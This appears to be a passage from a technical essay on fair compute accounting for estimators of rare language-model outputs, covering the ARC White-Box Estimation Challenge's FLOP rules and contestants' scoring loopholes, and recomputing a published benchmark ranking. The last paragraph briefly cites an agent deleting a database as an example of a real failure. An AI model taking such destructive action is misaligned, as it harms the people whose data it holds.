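All three have to be repeated for each model and distribution. With 256 targets, full-length tuning recovers the compute it uses only if an untuned sampler would need at least 4.5 times as many calls as a tuned one, while short trials do so if it would need 1.22 times as many. These figures exclude the compute for getting the tuning answers, which both methods can share. The reference answers would need more targets than there are tokens in the vocabulary to recover their compute by improving estimates, so they can't do so on one distribution. It makes sense to count their compute only as part of running the benchmark.

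Which setup compute to count depends on what the comparison is for. Parulekar and Liu reused the 2024 temperatures, so they spent no compute on tuning for those models and distributions. Anyone with a new model would have to tune again, unless an old temperature happened to fit. A comparison meant to predict the compute needed for a new model should therefore include any setup that model requires. It can leave out work that carries over unchanged, such as the trials Wu and Hilton ran to settle on a rule for choosing QLD's direction.

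The rule penalizes advice most. Suppose that a developer trains the 2-layer model on 10 billion tokens and uses the same amount of compute to explain it. At the usual estimate of six FLOPs per weight per token, including the unembedding, the explanation takes about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOPs, almost the same as one reference run of 2^32 inputs. The reference run applies to only one distribution, whereas the explanation would remain useful for any distribution that someone wanted to test, so by the second or third it might have taken less compute than separate reference runs.

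An estimator can make up for the compute spent on its advice only if it does better than sampling. The matching sampling principle guarantees only that it does no worse, and an estimator that merely matches sampling saves no compute per use. The Alignment Research Center expects a method that matches sampling in the worst case to beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. Whether "train and explain" is worth the extra compute depends entirely on that margin, which nobody has yet measured on a trained transformer.

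## A contest that had to write the rules down

A contest with prize money needs a rule for counting the compute used by anything a contestant might do, whereas a published comparison can leave parts of the accounting vague. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, had to write such rules for the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which offered more than $150,000 in prizes, most of it for the most accurate estimates within a fixed number of FLOPs. The organisers revised the rules several times, mostly because contestants kept finding computation that the rules undercounted.

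Each contestant submits a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer over Gaussian inputs. After each matrix multiplication, the MLP applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The program may sample random inputs, run them through the network and average the results, calculate the averages from the weights as cumulant propagation does, or combine the two methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

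The networks and the budget changed between rounds, as AIcrowd announced in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Round | Width | Layers | Budget per network, FLOPs | One forward pass, FLOPs | Passes in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10^10 | 1.05 million | 64,850 |
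| Phase 1, 18 June to 10 August | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10^11 | 4.2 million | 64,850 |
| Phase 2, to 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 2^41, or 2.2 × 10^12 | 33.6 million | 65,536 |

The Phase 2 budget of 2^41 FLOPs is enough for exactly 2^16 forward passes, the same number as Wu and Hilton's budget of model calls. Each of the 1,024 outputs of a layer takes 1,024 multiplications, 1,023 additions and one comparison for the ReLU, or 2^11 operations in total. A layer therefore takes 2^21 operations and the whole network takes 2^25. A real sampler gets slightly fewer passes, because it also has to draw the inputs and average the outputs.

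The contest concerns averages, not rare outputs. The two are related because the probability of an event is the average of an output that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which estimators of this general kind would eventually estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. But the contest scores don't measure accuracy on rare outputs. The best published entries had a mean squared error of about 2 × 10^-7, so a typical estimate was off by about 0.0004. For an event with a probability of 10^-7, always answering zero has a squared error of only 10^-14, but that answer is useless. The contest is relevant here because of how it counted compute, since it compared sampling with analysis at a fixed budget and gave contestants a strong motive to look for gaps in the definition of the budget.

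### The meter

Contestants write their programs with flopscope, a library that copies the functions of NumPy, the standard Python package for array arithmetic. It calculates the FLOPs of each operation from the sizes of the arrays, so the count doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. In *Where the closure family's floor actually is*, the team amalgonim measured flopscope's count for multiplying two 512 × 512 matrices as 268,173,312 FLOPs. That is 512 multiplications and 511 additions for each entry of the result, or almost exactly two FLOPs per multiply-add.

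Other prices changed during Phase 1. In June, in AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!*, the principle was to charge for computing on values and not for moving them around. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) lists the prices that replaced the June ones on 24 July:

| Operation | Price in June | Price from 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 32-bit numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplying 64-bit numbers | 1 | 2 |
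| Multiplying complex numbers | 1 | 6, or 12 at double precision |
| Copying or joining arrays, per number written | 0 | 1 |
| Sorting, or looking up entries in a table, per number written | 0 | 4 |

Exponentials and similar functions also count toward the FLOP total, at rates set in a file that covers 472 operations. These rates can't have mattered much. A sampler needs no exponentials, because ReLU only compares numbers with zero. A simple analytic method needs a few for each of the 8,192 neurons in a Phase 1 network, and even at 1,000 FLOPs per neuron they would use 0.003% of the budget. The rate for random numbers hardly matters either. Each input consists of 256 of them, so at 100 FLOPs each they would add 0.6% to the FLOPs for a forward pass.

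Flopscope can't count work that a program does in other ways, such as in plain Python or in compiled code that the contestant supplies. In the warm-up and Phase 1, AIcrowd charged for this work by the time it took:

C = F + λR

Here F is the number of FLOPs that flopscope counted, R is the residual time (the seconds spent outside flopscope), and λ is 10^11 FLOPs per second. One second outside flopscope therefore used 37% of the Phase 1 budget and would have used 147% of the warm-up budget. AIcrowd described the rate as unfavourable, to discourage contestants from working outside flopscope.

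Preparation did not count against the contest's compute budget. In AIcrowd's *Estimator Contract*, the budget covers the call in which a program estimates the averages for one network. A program can also have a setup function, which runs beforehand and receives the width, depth and budget but not the weights. The contract does not count this setup against the budget. Contestants could also include data files of up to 50 megabytes, and loading them did not count either. The files could contain the results of any amount of computation on the contestants' own machines because, as the organisers explained in AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), there is no way to track it.

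A contestant could have abused this freedom by storing answers for the public test networks. AIcrowd found that some entries were clearly fitted to those networks, down to their names. The organisers allowed this, but it could not help anyone win because only a private re-run on freshly generated networks would decide the prizes. New networks, like the random contexts in the matching sampling principle, make stored answers useless but leave the compute used for general preparation uncounted.

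### The score

For each network, the score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, and this share never counts as less than a tenth:

score = error × max(0.1, C/B)

Lower scores are better, and the final score is the average over all networks. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces the program's answers for that network with zeros and sets the multiplier to 1. One such failure among 50 networks adds about 0.02 to the average, which is enough to ruin an entry because good entries scored about 10^-7.

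With plain sampling, the amount of compute makes no difference over most of the range. If V is the variance of one sample, c its cost and n the number of samples, the error is V/n and the multiplier is cn/B. Their product is Vc/B, so n cancels and leaves the cost-variance product divided by the budget. Amalgonim matched this formula to the reference score that AIcrowd published for sampling, 6.47 × 10^-7. From that figure we can work out the rest for Phase 1:

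| Share of budget used | Inputs | Mean squared error | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64,850 | 6.5 × 10^-7 | 1 | 6.5 × 10^-7 |
| 50% | 32,425 | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 0.5 | 6.5 × 10^-7 |
| 10% | 6,485 | 6.5 × 10^-6 | 0.1 | 6.5 × 10^-7 |
| 1% | 649 | 6.5 × 10^-5 | 0.1 | 6.5 × 10^-6 |

So an unbiased sampler that uses between 10% and 100% of the budget can lower its score only by reducing the variance or the compute of each sample. A sampler with bias b gets its lowest score in that range by using only 10% of the budget, because its score is Vc/B + b²C/B, and the second term grows with the compute C.

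The 10% floor overstates the compute of any program that uses less than 10% of the budget. Covariance propagation, one of the example programs in AIcrowd's *Scoring Model*, uses about 404 million FLOPs, or 0.6% of the warm-up budget of 6.8 × 10^10. The score counts this as 10%, about 17 times what the program used.

This is enough to change a ranking. The example's error is 3.7 × 10^-5, so its score is 3.7 × 10^-6. Plain sampling's error depends on the variance of a neuron's output in the last layer. The weights are scaled so that the average squared output is 1, and the average squared mean is 0.83, which is the published error for answering zero everywhere. The variance is therefore about 0.17, and plain sampling would score 2.6 × 10^-6 and rank ahead of covariance propagation. With 404 million FLOPs, however, sampling could run only 385 inputs and would have an error of 4.4 × 10^-4, about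 12 times that of covariance propagation. For a method that uses this little compute, the contest in effect compares its accuracy with that of sampling on a tenth of the budget rather than sampling at equal compute.

The floor is still necessary because without it, a program that did no computation and answered zero would get a perfect score of zero. AIcrowd gives a similar reason, that inaccurate programs shouldn't dominate by using very little compute. An early version of the rules set the floor at 0.5, which would have overstated covariance propagation's compute by five times as much. Any floor makes some methods look worse than they are at low compute, so it would help to publish the unadjusted error and the FLOPs next to the score, as AIcrowd did for its examples.

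### Underpriced work

Contestants soon found operations that the rules undercounted. The June rules assigned the same compute to multiplying a complex number by a real one as to multiplying two real numbers, although a complex number holds two values. A program could therefore pack two samples into one complex number and halve its compute count. One contestant admitted on the forum that his latest two entries were accounting tricks and that their true score was around 2.5 × 10^-7. Others complained that they could no longer tell which scores on the leaderboard were real.

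A similar trick packed two 32-bit values into one 64-bit number. Copying data also didn't count as compute, so a program could calculate a large table once and then look up results without adding to its count. AIcrowd reported that many entries used these loopholes. Williawa's *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve that undercounts batched right-hand sides* described an ordinary bug, in which the function for solving systems of equations counted too little compute when a program solved many at once. The top entry at the time relied on this bug. AIcrowd corrected the counts and regraded the affected entries.

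The rules deliberately leave one loophole. A program can pack 32 yes-or-no values into one integer and process them all in what is counted as one operation. Flopscope can't distinguish such an integer from an ordinary number, and counting 32 operations each time would overstate the compute of everyone who uses integers normally. AIcrowd therefore permits packing, but the Alignment Research Center may adjust or disqualify an entry that uses it mainly to run more samples than the budget should allow.

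The most serious dispute was over time spent outside the library. AIcrowd counted this time at 10^11 FLOPs per second, which roughly matched one processor core, but contestants' code at first had access to eight. One contestant estimated that a modern core can perform 1.5 to 2 × 10^11 FLOPs per second on large matrix products. By that estimate, a program that kept all eight cores busy could do 12 to 16 times as much arithmetic as AIcrowd counted. AIcrowd checked a random sample of entries and found that the vast majority didn't do this, but some contestants had supplied their own compiled code to do it.

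AIcrowd then limited contestants' code to one core. By the same contestant's account, this changed the top scores about sixfold but did not end the practice. Some entries still had only 2 to 13 million counted FLOPs in a total charge of around 250 billion, so they did nearly all of their work outside flopscope. Even with one core, that work was charged only half to two-thirds as much as the same arithmetic inside the library.

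Time penalties also made scores depend on the machine. One contestant submitted the same code on two consecutive days in the warm-up and got a much larger time penalty on the second. According to AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions* thread, this happened because AIcrowd had changed how it assigned time to different categories, and it re-evaluated every entry. But according to another forum post, *Recommendation*, identical code still scored quite differently depending on how busy the grading machines were.

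Programs that stayed inside flopscope also had FLOPs added for time, because each call to the library takes a moment of ordinary Python. On its own machine, the team amalgonim found that joining two arrays counted as 2.1 million FLOPs under flopscope's listed counts and another 5.6 million for time. The team's scheme for skipping multiplications by zero seemed to reduce the work by a factor of 1.29, but it needed about 45 extra calls per layer, which used up nearly all of the saving. The effect was smaller on the contest's machines, and the team's whole entry ran for only 0.0175 seconds outside flopscope, less than 1% of the budget. For most honest entries, then, the FLOPs added for time mattered little, and the bigger problem was that the time rule counted too little compute for other entries.

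### The Phase 2 rules

*Recommendation* offered three remedies. AIcrowd could cap the outside time, raise λ to the hardware's real speed, or ban uncounted computation and count only FLOPs. Raising λ can't work well for every operation, because a processor may perform the operations in a matrix product about 100 times faster than the same number of exponentials.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd combined the ban with a cap. All computation must go through flopscope, and contestants may no longer use compiled code, extra threads or other numerical libraries. λ is zero, so a program's compute is measured only by its counted FLOPs. A program may spend up to 0.4 seconds per network outside the library, but only on deciding which operations to call next. If it takes longer, its answers for that network become zeros. AIcrowd's reason is that accuracy for a fixed amount of computation is meaningful only if everyone's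 computation is counted the same way.

A program that broke the rule and did arithmetic in those 0.4 seconds could perform 6 to 8 × 10^10 FLOPs on one core, or about 3% to 4% of the budget. That is far too little to decide a contest in which entries differ severalfold. Programs that follow the rule can still exceed the cap, because outside time grows with the number of calls. Amalgonim had warned before Phase 2 that splitting 32 matrix products into 512 smaller ones added about 0.3 seconds on its machine without changing the number of FLOPs.

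Two parts of the old rules appear to have survived. AIcrowd's list of changes includes nothing about the score, so the formula presumably kept its floor of 0.1, with F in place of C. Contestants can still include data files with fitted weights, tables and other precomputed results, although the organisers can reject a file they don't consider data. Phase 2 therefore measures the compute used on each new network much more strictly than Phase 1 did, but it still doesn't count the compute used to develop the method.

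### Sampling did well

The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd. The contestant jamesrahenry (2026) reached the same conclusion in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* from contestants' public descriptions of their methods. Most of the leading methods among these replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread as evenly as possible over all directions, a technique called cubature. Skye_nygaard (2026) scored 1.55 × 10^-7 this way in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

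The best publicly described entry, from Team Puffi, scored 9.1 × 10^-8, which is 7.1 times better than plain sampling. Its error was 3.4 times lower than that of plain sampling with the full budget, and it used only 48% of the budget. The program calculated statistics for the first layers from the weights and used them to correct the sampled averages, which reduced the error by about 18%.

Team Puffi's program ran 66,048 inputs, although the whole FLOP budget covered only 64,850 standard forward passes. It stayed within the budget by skipping multiplications by zero, since ReLU sets about half of all activations to zero, and by dropping neurons that seemed to output only zero. If the contest had counted model calls instead of FLOPs, these savings would not have helped and the program would have been over budget.

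Team Puffi also submitted a purely analytic program, an improved form of cumulant propagation. It scored 1.65 × 10^-6, about 2.6 times worse than plain sampling. Amalgonim measured one source of error in such methods. Many of them end by treating each neuron in the last layer as Gaussian before the ReLU and calculating its average output from a mean and a standard deviation. Amalgonim supplied almost perfect values for both, estimated from 4.2 million samples, and the error was still 8.8 × 10^-7. Averaging the same samples directly gave an error of 2.2 × 10^-8.

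The contest's scoring does not support amalgonim's conclusion that this ruled out the whole approach. A method that reached an error of 8.8 × 10^-7 with a tenth of the budget or less would score 8.8 × 10^-8, slightly better than Team Puffi's best. Analytic methods fell short in Phase 1 mainly because no published one could calculate the mean and standard deviation nearly that accurately after 32 layers.

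For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, which raised the ratio of width to depth from 8 to 64. AIcrowd said this was to make methods in the style of cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues had found that their method does best on wide, shallow networks. The change is reasonable for a contest meant to encourage research on such methods, but the Phase 2 ranking applies to networks of that shape. Even if an analytic method won Phase 2, sampling would still lead on networks 256 wide and 32 deep.

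The organisers offer a separate prize for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. The Alignment Research Center says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or careful performance optimization. Cubature is a borderline case because it uses no randomness but still relies on running inputs through the network. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, don't count such quasi-Monte Carlo estimators as mechanistic. At the contest's town hall in July, the organisers said they expected cumulant propagation to overtake quasi-Monte Carlo in the long run and planned to build a strong quasi-Monte Carlo baseline to test this.

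Contestants expected AIcrowd to announce the winners on 15 November. No results for either phase had appeared by early December 2026, so it is not yet known whether a sampling method or an analytic one won Phase 2.

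## Recomputing a published ranking

The contest's organisers could change the rules whenever contestants found a gap. Nobody can do that for a ranking that is already in print, but a reader can often recount the costs from the published figures and see whether the order changes. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the decision that the comparison should inform, such as which estimator to run on one feared output, or on several hundred outputs.
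2. List everything each method computes, including work done before the official budget starts.
3. Pick one unit and convert every item on the list into it.
4. Add up each method's total for a single target, and again for the whole suite.
5. Give the cheaper method the more expensive one's allowance and work out what error it would reach.
6. Report whether the order stays the same under every total.

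The benchmark's 2-layer model is the best case for recomputing the ranking, because Parulekar and Liu published both seconds and FLOPs for it. A developer worried about one particular output might use the result, as might an auditor who wants the probabilities of all 256 targets in a distribution.

### Five methods under four conventions

The table gives the cost per target. Apart from the model calls, the entries are calculations that start from published figures.

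| Estimator | Model calls, one target | FLOPs with gradients, one target | FLOPs per target, shared over 256 | Seconds per target, shared over 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 65,536 | 2.7 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^11 | at most 0.3 |
| ITGIS | 65,536 | 6.9 × 10^13 | 6.9 × 10^13 | 72 |
| MHIS | 65,536 | 6.9 × 10^13 | 6.9 × 10^13 | 132 |
| QLD | 65,536 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 3.4 × 10^12 | at most 1.6 |
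| GA-AMLS | 65,536 | 2.7 × 10^15 | 2.7 × 10^15 | 408 |

Each forward pass in naive sampling takes 4.1 × 10^8 FLOPs, with logits computed only at the last position. The compute counted for QLD and GA-AMLS includes collecting their activation pool. Nobody has published how long this takes, so the table uses an upper limit of 72 seconds, the time ITGIS takes to run the same number of forward passes plus backward passes. The table excludes the compute used for tuning and for the reference answers.

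Recomputing the ITGIS entry requires an assumption about gradients. Parulekar and Liu's MHIS total, which includes backward passes, is 3.0 times their ITGIS total, which doesn't. We'd expect this ratio if the two methods do the same work and a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. Under those assumptions, adding the missing backward passes to ITGIS makes the two totals equal, so the published threefold gap probably comes from counting backward passes for only one method.

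All five methods have the same figure in the first column, which is why the benchmark could describe their budgets as equal. In the third column, the largest figure is about 25,000 times the smallest.

### What each allowance would buy

To determine which method is more accurate at equal compute, we need to know how each method's error changes with compute, not just the ratio of the compute they use. Naive sampling is the only method here for which we can calculate that change without running anything.

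Parulekar and Liu's loss with α = 1.5 is convenient because it stays finite when an estimate is zero. If r is the estimate divided by the true probability, their closed form simplifies, for estimates above zero, to almost exactly

loss = 2(√r + 1/√r − 2)

so an estimate ten times too high or too low scores 3.0. When naive sampling draws N inputs for a target of probability q, the number of hits follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = Nq. Its expected loss is the penalty for answering zero times the chance of no hits, e^(−λ), plus the average of the formula above over the other outcomes.

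For a target of probability 10^-8, the expected number of hits λ is 0.065 with 6.5 million inputs, so there is a 94% chance of no hits. An estimate of zero has a loss of 103 at this probability, so the expected loss is about 97. With 1.65 billion inputs, λ is 16.5, an estimate of zero is almost impossible, and the expected loss is about 0.03.

To average over the benchmark, we need to know how rare its targets are. Parulekar and Liu sort the 1,951 targets of the 2-layer model into five bands by number of hits in the reference run. We assume that targets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale within each band. Each row of the next table shows the expected loss of naive sampling when it has the same allowance as one rival.

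| Rival | Rival's own loss | Naive, same calls, one target | Naive, same FLOPs, one target | Naive, same FLOPs, 256 targets | Naive, same seconds, 256 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 408 | 500 | 400 | 28 | 47 |
| MHIS | 469 | 500 | 400 | 28 | 33 |
| QLD | 53 | 500 | 500 | 130 | 290 |
| GA-AMLS | 40 | 500 | 76 | 0.4 | 16 |

(The rivals' losses differ from the published averages because every target counts equally here. The published averages give each distribution equal weight, although the hexadecimal one has fewer targets. The seconds column assumes that naive sampling runs no faster than ITGIS, so it overstates naive sampling's loss.)

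QLD beats naive sampling in every column. GA-AMLS wins when there is one target, whether compute is matched by calls or by FLOPs, and loses when there are 256 targets.

The two importance samplers do worst. For one target, they have a small lead over naive sampling at equal calls, but counting their gradients puts ITGIS level with naive sampling and MHIS behind it. The tie depends on the loss function, though. With α = 2, which penalizes a missed common target much more, naive sampling with the same FLOPs would have a loss of about 1.3 million for one target, compared with roughly 300,000 for each importance sampler. A developer with one target therefore still has some reason to prefer the importance samplers, but an auditor with 256 targets doesn't, because naive sampling at equal FLOPs beats them by a factor of more than ten under either loss.

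### GA-AMLS against naive sampling

The change is largest for GA-AMLS. For one target, it uses as many FLOPs as about 6.5 million forward passes, including the pool. For 256 targets, it uses the equivalent of 1.65 billion forward passes, which is 38% of the compute used by the reference run that supplied the benchmark's true probabilities.

These counts depend on how many FLOPs a forward pass takes. Parulekar and Liu's total for ITGIS implies 3.5 × 10^8 FLOPs per pass. At that rate, GA-AMLS's compute is enough for 7.6 million passes for one target and 1.95 billion for the suite, which is 45% of the reference run. With 1.95 billion inputs, naive sampling would average 195 hits on a target of probability 10^-7, 20 hits at 10^-8, and 2 at 10^-9. Twenty hits give a relative error of about 22%, far smaller than GA-AMLS's typical error.

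The averages hide large differences between common and rare targets. This table uses the higher figure for compute per pass, which favours GA-AMLS. Its last three columns are calculations.

| True probability | Targets | QLD | GA-AMLS | Naive, FLOPs of one target | Naive, seconds of 256 targets | Naive, FLOPs of 256 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^-9 to 4.7 × 10^-9 | 413 | 108 | 18 | 48 | 38 | 1.7 |
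| 4.7 × 10^-9 to 1.2 × 10^-8 | 246 | 76 | 17 | 85 | 43 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 × 10^-8 to 4.7 × 10^-8 | 311 | 51 | 21 | 137 | 18 | 0.01 |
| 4.7 × 10^-8 to 4.7 × 10^-7 | 465 | 36 | 28 | 136 | 0.3 | below 0.01 |
| above 4.7 × 10^-7 | 516 | 15 | 89 | 3.5 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Given the FLOPs of one GA-AMLS estimate, naive sampling is far better than GA-AMLS on the most common targets and far worse on the rest. Given the FLOPs of 256 estimates, naive sampling is better in every band. Noise in the reference probabilities would add at most about 0.1 to its loss in the rarest band and less elsewhere, too little to change the comparison. If the program unnecessarily computed logits at every position, the same FLOPs would cover only 380 million inputs, and naive sampling's loss would still average about 5, compared with 40 for GA-AMLS.

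Matching by seconds gives a more even result. At the pace of ITGIS, naive sampling could run 95 million inputs in the 29 hours GA-AMLS takes. With that many inputs, naive sampling is better for probabilities above about 10^-8, and GA-AMLS is better below that. But 95 million is a minimum. If the hardware performed forward passes at the same FLOPs per second as GA-AMLS's large matrix products, naive sampling could run all 1.65 billion inputs in 29 hours. Timing naive sampling for a minute on the same machine would show where in this range the number of inputs falls.

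Naive sampling needs about 22 million inputs to match GA-AMLS's average loss of 40. If it gets the same FLOPs per target as GA-AMLS, it accumulates that many inputs by the fourth target. If it gets the same number of seconds per target instead, it takes until about the sixtieth. So the result for a single target doesn't hold for even a small suite of targets when compute is measured in FLOPs.

Three things could change this comparison. First, the GA-AMLS settings may well be wasteful. The method would need to use 75 times fewer FLOPs to match naive sampling on 256 targets. Cutting activations from 2,000 to 200 and steps per stage from 900 to 120 would save that much, but nobody has tested whether the method would remain as accurate.

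Another is the treatment of zeros. Almost all of naive sampling's loss on a single target comes from reporting zero when a search finds nothing. If it reported 10^-8 instead, its average loss with 6.5 million inputs would drop from 76 to about 1, well below GA-AMLS's 40. Choosing that value requires knowing roughly how rare the targets are, but GA-AMLS's lead on a single target is still much less solid than the figures of 40 and 76 suggest.

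The last is the shape of the loss. Changing α from 1.5 to 2 does not change the order in any of the comparisons. With α = 2, GA-AMLS averages about 14,000 per target. Naive sampling would score about 50,000 if given the FLOPs of one GA-AMLS estimate, 3,800 if given the running time of 256 estimates, and 42 if given the FLOPs of 256 estimates.

The order of GA-AMLS and QLD is much easier to reverse. The published averages for this model are 51 for GA-AMLS and 54 for QLD. Counting every target equally widens the gap in favour of GA-AMLS, to 40 against 53. But the rarest targets also have the least reliable reference probabilities, and if we drop the 413 that appeared fewer than 20 times in the reference run, QLD leads by 38 to 45. Parulekar and Liu ran the same check and for this reason avoid claiming that GA-AMLS is uniformly better. The published settings also don't allow a comparison at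 QLD's compute budget, because QLD's FLOPs per target in a suite would cover about 34 of the roughly 27,000 steps in a GA-AMLS estimate.

### An order that more budget can't change

In the 2024 results, MHIS had a lower loss than QLD on the 2-layer model. QLD uses about a twentieth as much compute per target in a suite, so it seems fair to give it more samples before ranking the two. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its loss fell at first but then levelled off above the losses of the importance samplers.

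A larger budget can't reduce an estimator's bias. If QLD's bias alone puts its error above MHIS's, no way of counting compute can put QLD ahead, because each one only gives QLD a larger or smaller budget. The ranking at MHIS's budget therefore holds however much compute QLD's samples take.

The ranking might not hold at QLD's compute budget. With the FLOPs QLD uses per target in a suite, MHIS could make about 3,300 calls, including gradients, or about 100 steps for each of its random walks. The published settings would discard all of these steps as warm-up. MHIS would need a much shorter warm-up to produce any estimate, and nobody has reported how accurate that estimate would be. An equal-compute comparison can either raise QLD's budget or cut MHIS's, and the plateau is evidence only about the first case.

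The later bug fix weakens the argument further. The search for QLD's shortest vector should have tolerated tiny violations of the inequalities, but the old code instead treated an inequality as violated when a vector satisfied it by only a tiny margin. The shortest vector always lies on the boundary of the allowed region, where at least one inequality is only just satisfied, so the bug affected exactly the points where the search should have ended. Wu and Hilton had mentioned tolerance bugs in a footnote but expected them to be harmless.

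A different vector splits the activations differently, which can change QLD's bias. Fixing the bug can therefore lower the plateau, which more samples can't do. The plateau still shows that sample size didn't limit the old code's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the corrected QLD is worse than MHIS. On the uncorrected scores, the corrected QLD is far ahead.

### Curves instead of one budget

A comparison at a single compute budget gives one error for each method, which doesn't show whether the method is still improving or has levelled off. A reader who disagrees with the budget therefore can't correct the result. Plotting each method's error against compute makes that correction possible. If a reader decides that one method's samples take three times as much compute as its developers assumed, they can multiply the compute at every point on its curve by three and see whether the curves now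 cross.

The calculated curve for naive sampling falls from an average loss of about 500 at 65,536 inputs to 130 at 2.1 million, 47 at 17 million, 16 at 95 million and 0.4 at 1.65 billion. It falls below QLD's loss of 53 at about 13 million inputs. A reader who disagrees with the table's compute figure for a forward pass, or thinks a suite should have 50 targets instead of 256, can recalculate the number of inputs and read the corresponding loss off the curve.

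ARC published a plot of this kind for cumulant propagation on networks with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256. It shows mean squared error against FLOPs, and the best versions of cumulant propagation have lower error than sampling at equal FLOPs across seven orders of magnitude of compute. A reader who knows how much slower cumulant propagation runs per FLOP than sampling can shift the curves accordingly and see how much of the advantage remains when compute is measured in seconds.

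It also helps to compare the compute each estimator needs to reach the same error. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports its results this way. It estimates how often a language model's output for a fixed prompt contains a rare event, such as a particular token. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, samples from the copy, and reweights the results. For token events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the paper reports that the method is on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, counting the compute for training.

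That figure would be much higher if it left out the compute used for training. On the small model GPT-2, the trained copy needed 128 samples per estimate for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average over events rarer than 10^-7. For an event with probability 10^-7, naive sampling needs 30 million samples, or three expected hits, to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at all. Counting samples alone would therefore have given an advantage of more than 200,000, and most of the difference between that and 800 must be the compute used for training.

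Yang and colleagues also chose their measure of error with curves like these in mind. Importance sampling occasionally gives a huge overestimate, and the average squared error depends heavily on whether the test includes one. An estimate 10 times too high has a squared relative error of 81, and one 100 times too high has 9,801, while an underestimate never has more than 1. Yang and colleagues instead use the error that 95% of repeated runs stay within. This takes only a modest number of runs to measure, but it doesn't reflect the size of the errors in the worst 5%.

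When there are no curves, the next best test is to compare the methods under the convention least favourable to the winner. If the winner still leads, its lead doesn't depend on how compute is counted. For QLD against naive sampling, that convention has many targets, counts only FLOPs, assumes QLD unembeds its pool again for every target, and lets naive sampling share every input across targets. With 256 targets, naive sampling gets 2.1 million inputs but needs 13 million to match QLD. Closing the gap would take about 1,600 targets. If QLD stored the logits of its pool, even using the whole vocabulary as targets wouldn't close it.

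QLD therefore leads on average at any likely suite size, but it doesn't lead on the rarest targets. On targets below 4.7 × 10^-9, its loss is 108, about twice the loss from always answering zero.

GA-AMLS fails the same test against naive sampling, since the advantage it has for one target disappears by the fourth target. Anyone who quotes the single-target result therefore has to state the convention for counting compute, though this doesn't make that result wrong.

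### Signs of an unsafe comparison

Some problems are visible before any recalculation.

- The costs of different methods cover different work. The FLOP counts for ITGIS and MHIS are one example. Counts of samples cause the same trouble elsewhere, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) points out about its own results. It compares ordinary repeated sampling with retokenization, which splits the same prompt into different and usually more numerous tokens. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, ordinary sampling came out ahead once both methods had the same budget of prompt tokens. Even that budget leaves out the tokens of the answers.

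- The cost per target excludes a shared pool. Parulekar and Liu describe QLD as one to two orders of magnitude cheaper than any sampling-based method. In seconds and without the pool, that is right. For someone with a single target, who has to collect the pool first, QLD uses only 2.6 times fewer FLOPs than ITGIS or MHIS with gradients included.

- The paper describes tuning but not its cost. If the number of trial runs is known and their length isn't, as with the temperatures of ITGIS and MHIS, the reader can at least calculate the cost for short and long trials and see whether the order depends on it.

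- The baseline gets a smaller budget than the method it is meant to test. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) notes that comparisons at equal compute appear mostly in papers that propose a new method and want to show it winning. Its own test treats plain repeated sampling as a control, and at equal token cost two more elaborate methods, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, lost to it.

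- The baseline can't share work that it could easily share. This is what happens when naive sampling gets 65,536 fresh inputs for each of 256 targets. The 800-fold gain of Yang and colleagues has the same limit, because a single set of naive samples can serve every token event on the same prompt, while their method trains a new copy of the model for each. About 800 such events would cancel the average gain. They rely on this sharing themselves to get their reference values, by adding up the model's next-token probabilities along ordinary outputs, which gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at once. They withhold it from the competing methods on purpose, since most real failures, such as an agent deleting a database, have no such shortcut.
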